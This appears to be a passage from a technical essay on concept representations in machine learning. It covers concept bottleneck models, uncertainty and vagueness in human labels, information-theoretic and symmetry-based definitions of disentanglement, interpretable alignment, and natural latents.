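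To get better data, the researchers showed 89 people two photos each and asked them to give a percentage for every possible value of 28 features, such as wing colour and tail shape. This produced 4,984 sets of percentages, named CUB-S. Most people's percentages were reasonably accurate, partly because many were correct zeros for rare features such as purple feathers. On average, people gave too little probability to unlikely values and too much to likely ones, and they chose 0 and 100 most often. Some of this apparent error may come from the scoring, which treated the species average as the correct answer, so someone who was rightly unsure about a hidden tail looked badly calibrated.

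The models handled these answers poorly. Training on uncertain labels recovered some of the lost accuracy, but some corrections still turned right answers into wrong ones. The test was harder than usual because the models had misclassified about half of the photos. The test also doesn't separate vagueness from missing evidence, because the same percentages recorded uncertainty about a hidden tail and about a color on the vague border between buff and yellow.

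Later work has improved how models estimate uncertainty without resolving this ambiguity. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows example photos where a new training loss leads to higher uncertainty for visually unclear concepts, while the probabilistic model ProbCBM often gives them low uncertainty. With the new loss, the uncertainty is $c(1-c)$, where $c$ is the predicted probability of the concept, so any concept predicted at 0.6 gets an uncertainty of 0.24, whether the dog is a borderline case or the photo is dark. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure how reliable a language model's concept labels are and use this in training. Their method is better suited to labels that may be wrong than to labels with no right answer.

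Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, try to separate the sources. Their example is a restaurant review that says "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model that gives a 60% probability of praise for the service may have seen too few sentences like this, or the sentence may be ambivalent, so that competent readers would disagree however much data there was. Their method, CREDENCE, uses two separate signals for each concept:

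- Five small networks each predict the concept from the same text, and the variance between their predictions measures what the model hasn't learned. The lowest and highest predictions also give an interval, such as 0.6 to 0.8, in place of a single probability.
- A further output learns to predict how much human annotators disagree.

The researchers measured the rank correlation between the second signal and actual disagreement, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The table compares the version of CREDENCE built on DistilBERT, a small language model, with the best result among eight other methods.

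| Texts | Correlation with disagreement, CREDENCE | Same, best other method | Accuracy on the final task, CREDENCE | Same, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.74 | 0.36 | 68.2% | 71.1% |
| Emotions in online comments | 0.18 | 0.12 | 45.3% | 48.2% |
| Hate speech | 0.41 | 0.27 | 72.1% | 74.5% |

A large part of the advantage is unsurprising, because CREDENCE trains directly on disagreement and the other methods don't. Its best figure, on the restaurant reviews, may also have little to do with vagueness. The researchers measured disagreement there by how often annotators answered "unknown", which they did for 52% of the labels. A review that never mentions noise probably gets "unknown" for noise, which reflects missing evidence rather than vagueness. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two signals can't merge because they come from different parameters. But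 separate parameters can still learn to respond to the same texts, so whether the signals differ has to be measured.

They propose to act on the signals by collecting more data where the model has learned too little and sending ambiguous cases to a person. For a vague concept, that person only adds an eleventh opinion to the ten, unless they have the authority to decide where the boundary lies. For example, an airline that carries large dogs in the hold needs a height limit in centimetres, and once it sets one, the model needs a latent for height.

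## When "one latent per concept" has a definite meaning

When an airline sets a height limit in centimetres, it gives "large" a precise meaning, so anyone can check whether a latent matches it. Most concepts have no such rule, and whether a latent stands for one of them depends on how we define "stands for". Many researchers define it with a table of derivatives, which does not apply to yes-or-no concepts. The two main alternatives are based on transformations and on information, and both are easy to try on "dog", "animal", "furry" and "large".

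### One transformation for each factor

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from changes that someone could make to the world. In its example, an object on a grid can move sideways, move up and down, or shift its colour around a circle of hues. If the object leaves the grid on one side, it comes back on the other, so every move can be undone. The moves form a mathematical *group*, which splits into three subgroups, one for each kind of move.

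Let $f$ turn a state of the world $w$ into latents, and let $g$ be a move. A representation is disentangled if, for two kinds of move,

$$f(g\cdot w)=g\cdot f(w)\qquad\text{and}\qquad (g_1,g_2)\cdot(z_1,z_2)=(g_1\cdot z_1,\;g_2\cdot z_2).$$

Under the first equation, each move in the world has a matching change in the latents. Under the second, the latents fall into blocks, and each kind of move changes only its own block. A block can contain several latents. For example, placing hue on a circle, so that every colour shift is a rotation, takes two latents. A VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained on the grid world came close to this structure with one latent per factor, but it laid each factor out along a line and so did not represent the wrap-around.

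The equations contain no probabilities, so correlated concepts can satisfy them. "Dog" and "furry" do, because all four combinations exist and one can imagine changing either concept alone. "Dog" and "animal" can't both have their own latent in this sense. Suppose a move changes "dog" from no to yes and leaves "animal" as it is. By the second equation, it must act on the "dog" latent in the same way whatever the value of the "animal" latent. A move that turns a cat into a dog would therefore also turn a teapot into a dog that isn't an animal, which is impossible.

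Moves that skip the impossible cases don't avoid this, because their order matters. If one move swaps dogs with cats and leaves teapots alone, and another swaps cats with teapots and leaves dogs alone, a cat that goes through both ends up as a dog when the dog swap comes first and as a teapot when the teapot swap comes first. Higgins and colleagues describe the same obstacle for rotations in three dimensions, where a quarter turn about one axis followed by a quarter turn about another gives a different result in the reverse order. On their definition, such rotations have to share one block. "Dog" and "animal" also have to share one, with three states for dogs, other animals and everything else.

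Even for "dog" and "furry", the definition accepts more than one answer. The possible moves are flipping "dog", flipping "furry" and flipping both, and any two of them generate the third. If we choose "flip dog" and "flip both" as the basic moves, the matching latents are "furry", which changes only when both flip, and "exactly one of dog and furry", which changes only when "dog" flips. This pair is disentangled with respect to that choice. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that some ways of splitting up the grid world's moves would mix colour with position, and they assume that someone has supplied the "natural" split. They expect agents to discover natural splits by acting on the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes such interaction a requirement. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*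 (2020) gives a way to measure a stricter version of the definition, in which every move acts linearly on the latents. Both papers still define disentanglement relative to a given split.

### Minimal and sufficient latents

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Rethinking Disentanglement Under Dependent Factors of Variation*, base their definition on information, so that it applies when factors depend on each other. Let $X$ be the input, $Y_i$ a concept's label and $Z_j$ the latent meant for it. The latent is *minimal* if it carries nothing about the input beyond the label, and *sufficient* if it carries everything that the input reveals about the label:

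$$I(Z_j;X\mid Y_i)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y_i;X\mid Z_j)=0.$$

The first quantity is the one that Almudévar and colleagues penalised in their bottleneck models. Real latents rarely reach zero on either, so Almudévar and Ortega turn the conditions into scores between 0 and 1:

$$m_{ij}=\frac{I(Z_j;Y_i)}{I(Z_j;X)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{I(Z_j;Y_i)}{I(Y_i;X)}.$$

Minimality, $m_{ij}$, is the share of the latent's information that concerns the concept. Sufficiency, $s_{ij}$, is the share of the available information about the concept that the latent captures. A whole model's score is the average of the best-match scores for each latent or concept.

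A latent that copies a definite label gets 1 on both new scores, however that label relates to others. The "dog" latent shares 0.236 bits with "animal" only because the labels themselves do. The mutual information gap, an older score, is lower for perfect latents because of this overlap, and exact copies of "dog" and "animal" get only 0.67 and 0.76. The new scores also distinguish two faults of sparse autoencoders. The table uses the photo collection, in which 20% of the photos show dogs and 30% show other animals.

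| Latent meant for "animal" | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| exact copy of the label | 1 | 1 |
| absorbed: on for animals except dogs | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| hedged: 0.89 for other animals, 1.34 for dogs | 0.67 | 1 |

Hedging lowers only minimality, while absorption lowers both scores.

Almudévar and Ortega tested the scores on latents they built by hand. They used four factors with five levels each. Each factor mixes its own random number with those of the other three, and a setting $\delta$ controls the mixture, so that the factors are independent at $\delta=1$ and identical at $\delta=1/4$. A second setting, $\alpha$, controls how much each latent mixes its own factor with the other three. At $\alpha=1$ a latent depends only on its own factor, so a good score should be 1 for every $\delta$. Minimality and sufficiency met this test. The FactorVAE score, the mutual information gap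 and two other scores never reached their maximum when the factors were fully dependent. The mutual information gap and the two main parts of DCI fell short of 1 even for independent factors, and the DCI parts barely changed with the dependence between factors.

They also trained 36 encoders on each of three image collections. Sufficiency predicted how accurately a classifier could recover a factor from one latent and 1,000 labelled examples. Its rank correlation with that accuracy held up as dependence increased, while those of the older scores fell sharply. This is partly expected, because sufficiency itself measures how much a single latent reveals about a factor. Minimality tracked how little a latent changes when someone changes the other factors, and the older scores had weak or even negative correlations with that property.

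The scores apply only to the population they were computed on. At $\delta=1/4$ the four factors are copies of each other, so a latent that averages all four gets a perfect score. Almudévar and Ortega want the score to rise with dependence in this way, since a latent that also encodes a strongly correlated factor still carries mostly information about its own factor. But someone who plans to use a "height" latent in a population where foot length and height are no longer correlated can't rely on a score from the original population.

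### One borderline dog is enough

To compute the scores, Almudévar and Ortega replace $I(Y_i;X)$ with $H(Y_i)$, the total uncertainty about the label. This is correct if the input determines the label. The input doesn't determine the label for a vague concept, because two people can give different answers about the same collie. Let $Y$ be the answer of a person picked at random.

A model computes its latent from the photo alone. Once the photo is known, the person's answer therefore tells nothing more about the latent, so $p(z|x,y)=p(z|x)$. If the latent is minimal, the reverse also holds, and once the answer is known the photo tells nothing more, so $p(z|x,y)=p(z|y)$. Together these give

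$$p(z|x)=p(z|y)\qquad\text{for every photo } x \text{ and answer } y \text{ that occur together.}$$

If every photo can get either answer, this chain of equalities links all photos and both answers, so $p(z|x)$ has to be the same for every photo and the latent carries no information about the photo. But a sufficient latent has to carry all the information the photos contain about the answers. So no latent can be both minimal and sufficient unless the photos contain no information about the answers. Information theorists call the first part of this argument the double Markov property.

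With yes-or-no answers, a single kind of borderline dog has the same effect. Suppose everyone calls wolfhounds large, nobody calls chihuahuas large, and people disagree about collies. Collies occur with both answers, so $p(z|\text{yes})=p(z|\text{collie})=p(z|\text{no})$. Wolfhounds occur only with "yes" and chihuahuas only with "no", so $z$ has the same distribution for them too. The latent therefore carries no information about whether a dog is called large, even though everyone agrees about wolfhounds and chihuahuas.

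The scores are less strict, since they fall gradually as a concept gets vaguer. If 45% of the dogs are wolfhounds, 45% are chihuahuas and 10% are collies, which half of people call large, a latent that is on for wolfhounds and collies gets 0.76 for minimality and 0.84 for sufficiency. More vagueness lowers the scores further. Suppose half of the dogs are tall and half are short, the photo shows which, and a random person calls a tall dog large 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time. The photo gives one bit of information about the dog's height, and the person's answer shares $1-H(0.1)=0.53$ bits with it.

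| Latent | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| exact copy of tall or short | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| right about the height 90% of the time | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| right about the height 60% of the time | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Adding noise to the latent raises its minimality, because noise removes proportionally more information about the height than about the answer. Minimality can't exceed $(1-2\times0.1)^2=0.64$ for any latent that carries information. A nearly useless latent therefore gets the best minimality, close to 0.64, while one that follows the dog's height perfectly gets only 0.53. If sufficiency had $H(Y)$ in its denominator, the exact copy would also get only 0.53 for sufficiency.

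One reply is that the latent should hold the share of people who would say "large", the forecast suggested earlier for vague concepts. The photo determines this share, at least when the dog is clearly visible, so a latent that copies the share is minimal and sufficient for it. This copy also holds the least information of any latent that is sufficient for single answers, because every such latent determines the share. The problem with single answers shrinks as more people answer. If ten people judge each dog in the last example and $Y$ is the number who say "large", the exact copy's minimality rises from 0.53 to 0.997.

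The reply works, but it changes the concept, because the right value for the same dog can now depend on who the raters are. Separate shares also don't show how many people apply both words. If 60% of people call the collie large and 60% call it heavy, anything from 20% to 60% may call it both. Two latents can therefore each be sufficient for their own concept but not for the pair. A designer who needs the pair has to add a third latent or represent the raters' cutoffs.

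### Choosing the list

Minimality and sufficiency measure latents against a list of concepts chosen in advance. Four yes-or-no concepts have $2^4=16$ combinations. Each way of choosing which combinations count as "yes" defines a concept, so there are $2^{16}=65{,}536$ possible concepts, including "animal except dog" and "exactly one of dog and furry". Because every dog is an animal, only 12 of the 16 combinations can occur, but that still leaves $2^{12}=4{,}096$ concepts, any two of which differ on at least one possible photo.

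If the four concepts could combine freely, about 54 billion different lists of four yes-or-no concepts would describe every photo as fully as the original list, not counting changes of order or swaps of "yes" and "no". Latents that copy the labels of any of these lists are perfectly minimal and sufficient.

Which concepts look simple depends on the words one starts with, so simplicity doesn't settle the choice. "Animal except dog" looks contrived to someone who has the word "animal". Someone whose basic words are "dog" and "other animal", as in one of the three encodings of nested concepts, would need a longer phrase for "animal". Statistics give a better reason to prefer some lists. Rosch and colleagues argued that people's categories follow clusters of attributes, and "dog" predicts barking, four legs and a tail much better than "exactly one of dog and furry" does. But many categories predict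 attributes, including "dog", "poodle" and "animal", so prediction alone doesn't single out one list. Three other lines of work base the choice on the person who will use the latents, the way the data were collected, or what two models have in common.

### Concepts that belong to a person

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, take the list of concepts from the person who has to understand the model. They distinguish this person's concepts from the factors that generated the data. For example, the biology that ripens an apple is a factor that means nothing to most people, but anyone can use the concept "red". A doctor and a patient also need different lists, because "intraepithelial" is informative to the doctor but meaningless to the patient.

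They define a good match through *name transfer*. Picture a person with one knob for each concept, who turns the knobs and watches the latents. If turning "colour" moves one latent in a way the person can follow, that latent can take the name "colour". A representation is *aligned* with the concepts $G$ if each latent that is meant to be readable has the form

$$M_j=\mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},N_j\big),$$

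where $\pi(j)$ is the one concept that latent $j$ follows, $N_j$ is independent noise, and $\mu_j$ rises or falls steadily with the concept on average. The last condition makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. Consider a latent that follows size alone but gives the values 7, 2 and 9 to small, medium and large things. It is minimal and sufficient, because mutual information ignores the order of values, but nobody could guess what raising it would do. In another respect alignment is looser than "one latent per concept", because several latents may follow the same concept. A model with one latent for temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit still qualifies. Marconato and colleagues also prove that aligned latents have no leakage from concepts they are not meant to follow.

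Their example of concepts that affect each other is a piece of metal whose colour changes as it heats up. When the person turns the temperature knob, the colour latent should move too, and in an aligned model it does, because the colour itself has changed. Turning a teapot into a dog also moves two latents, "dog" and "animal". But painting hot metal can separate its colour from its temperature, whereas no intervention can produce a dog that is not an animal. The requirement that a latent ignore forced changes to the other concepts can therefore apply only to possible combinations of concepts. Name transfer still works for these combinations. Going from a dog to a cat moves only "dog", and going from a cat to a teapot moves only "animal".

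Alignment covers how the latents change when the world changes, but not what happens when someone edits them. Marconato and colleagues describe a model whose temperature and colour latents both match the person's concepts. If someone sets the temperature latent to hot, they expect the metal to glow, but the colour latent doesn't change. A plain concept bottleneck has the same fault, since editing "dog" has no effect on "animal". To rule this out, Marconato and colleagues require that editing a latent have the same consequences as changing the matching concept in the person's understanding of how the concepts are connected.

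They acknowledge that perfect alignment doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person may be inattentive or overloaded. Perfect alignment also isn't strictly necessary, since people can communicate with slightly different concepts. A model that sorts apples needs its "red" to match the user's, but perhaps not its "blue". No existing measure of alignment suits concepts that influence each other. The labels should also come from the person concerned, which is expensive, so they suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from that person.

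Vague concepts are harder to fit in. If ten people draw the line for "large" at ten different heights, one latent for height rises with each person's concept. But if the list includes two of those people's concepts, the latent doesn't follow either one alone. Among dogs that Alice calls large, the ones Bob also calls large are taller, so the latent still varies with Bob's concept when Alice's is held fixed.

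### Concepts that someone has filtered for

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, ask which concepts a learner can recover from data when the concepts may be correlated in any way. They assume that each input is a one-to-one function of some hidden numbers $Z$, and that a concept is a weighted sum $\langle a,Z\rangle$ of those numbers, such as how red an object is. Experiments with language models and image networks have often found concepts encoded in this linear way. The learner gets an ordinary collection and several filtered ones, such as a set of pictures chosen because the object looks dark red. The filtering is noisy, so a picture with concept value $\langle a,z\rangle$ gets into a collection filtered for the value $b$ with a probability proportional to

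$$e^{-(b-\langle a,z\rangle)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Height and foot length show why this helps. Take one collection of people filtered to look about 170 cm tall and another filtered to look about 180 cm tall. For a person of height $h$, the logarithm of how much more common that person is in the second collection than in the first is

$$\frac{(h-170)^2-(h-180)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}=\frac{10\,h}{\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

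How common that person was in the original population has cancelled out, and so has every correlation between height and foot length. A classifier that learns to tell the two collections apart must compute height, up to a shift and a rescaling. The 45-degree blends that independence penalties fail to rule out give the wrong answer here.

Rajendran and colleagues prove that the same idea works for $n$ concepts with about $n+2$ collections, including the unfiltered one. Earlier theory typically required about as many collections as hidden numbers, so with a thousand hidden numbers and five concepts of interest, the requirement falls from about a thousand collections to about seven. The learner doesn't need to know which concepts each collection was filtered for. The main conditions are that no concept is a weighted sum of the others, that the filter noise is Gaussian, that the filters vary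 enough, and that for each pair of concepts some collection was filtered for the first and not for the second. In synthetic tests with two to four concepts among three to eight hidden numbers, the recovered values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true ones, and their average correlation with the true concepts ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

The choice of filters determines which concepts are on the list. The theorem applies just as well to a filter for "exactly one of dog and furry", measured on some scale. It also requires concepts that are matters of degree, since the proof assumes a smooth density over the hidden numbers. Yes-or-no labels don't fit, but a score for how strongly a photo suggests "dog" might, even if a high "dog" score always comes with a high "animal" score. The noise is meant to cover fuzzy concepts, but the example given is a person recognising a car in mist, where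 the uncertainty comes from missing evidence. If raters disagree about "large" because some judge by height and others by weight, no single weighted sum with Gaussian noise describes the filter, and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Latents that another model must also have

The definition in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) doesn't start from a list. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent has to account for everything that connects the two parts, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent is known, a condition they call *mediation*. They then ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

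The answer is that this holds exactly when her latent also has *redundancy*, meaning that each part alone is enough to determine it:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0.$$

A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. For one direction of the proof, suppose Alice can read her latent off either part. Her latent is then information that the two parts share, and Bob's latent must contain everything they share. For the other direction, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once $X_1$ is known, nothing more about it can depend on $X_2$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$.

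The standard example is a gas in a closed container. The temperature can be worked out from any sizeable chunk, and once it is known, measuring one chunk doesn't help predict a distant one. Alice and Bob may describe the gas in very different terms, but the temperature can be computed from any description that accounts for the link between the chunks. The guarantee still holds approximately when these conditions are slightly violated. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. Knowing one batch's result leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's, mostly from coins within about 0.03 of fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

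In a photo, let $X_1$ be the animal's front half and $X_2$ its back half. "Dog" is redundant, since either half shows that the animal is a dog. But it doesn't mediate, because the two halves also share the dog's breed, its coat colour and the lighting. A natural latent for the two halves would have to contain this whole bundle of information. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two natural latents for the same parts determine each other, and that a natural latent determines every redundant variable, so "dog" and "animal" can both be computed from the bundle. But the theorem doesn't show how to divide the bundle into concepts, and any one-to-one recoding of the bundle is just as natural. To isolate one component, someone has to pick parts of the world that share little else, such as two photos, taken separately, of different members of the same species. Even then, the natural latent would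 be the species and not the yes-or-no concept "dog".

Vague concepts behave much as they did under minimality. When two people are each asked whether the same dog is large, with the 90% and 10% figures from before, all four pairs of answers occur. Only a constant can then be determined from each answer separately, and a constant doesn't explain why the answers usually agree, so there is no exact natural latent. Two panels of 1,000 people come closer, because either panel gives nearly the same estimate of the share who say "large", and the panels are independent once that share is known. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about a die of unknown bias, rolled many times. The share is therefore a reasonable target for a latent, and other models of the same raters are likely to have it in some form.

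This is a partial answer to the translation problem in the ARC report, where a person wants to find "the diamond is in the room" among a predictor's variables. The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but it doesn't provide the function, which may be too complicated to learn from easy cases. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them. And natural latents don't always exist. In the exact case, one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either part and accounts for all of the dependence between them.

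Some of these limits might loosen if each part only had to give nearly all the information about the latent that the other part gives, without determining its value. Suppose temperature decides both whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Neither observation reveals the exact temperature, but once the mirror has been seen, the skin gives almost no further information about it. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a *stochastic* natural latent, and conjectured that wherever one exists approximately, a natural latent in the strict sense exists with a comparable error. In this example, the strict latent would be the coarser variable of whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog, provided that skin reacts at about the same temperature.

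In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof of the conjecture, but one step was invalid. That October, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found the error. It also proved a replacement for the faulty step, using a different measure of approximation. In January 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* described cases where the original step fails by an unlimited amount, but still expressed belief in the conjecture. A new proof settled it in August 2026. If two observations share a fuzzy concept in this sense, they also share a sharper one, which may be coarser than the concept people started with.
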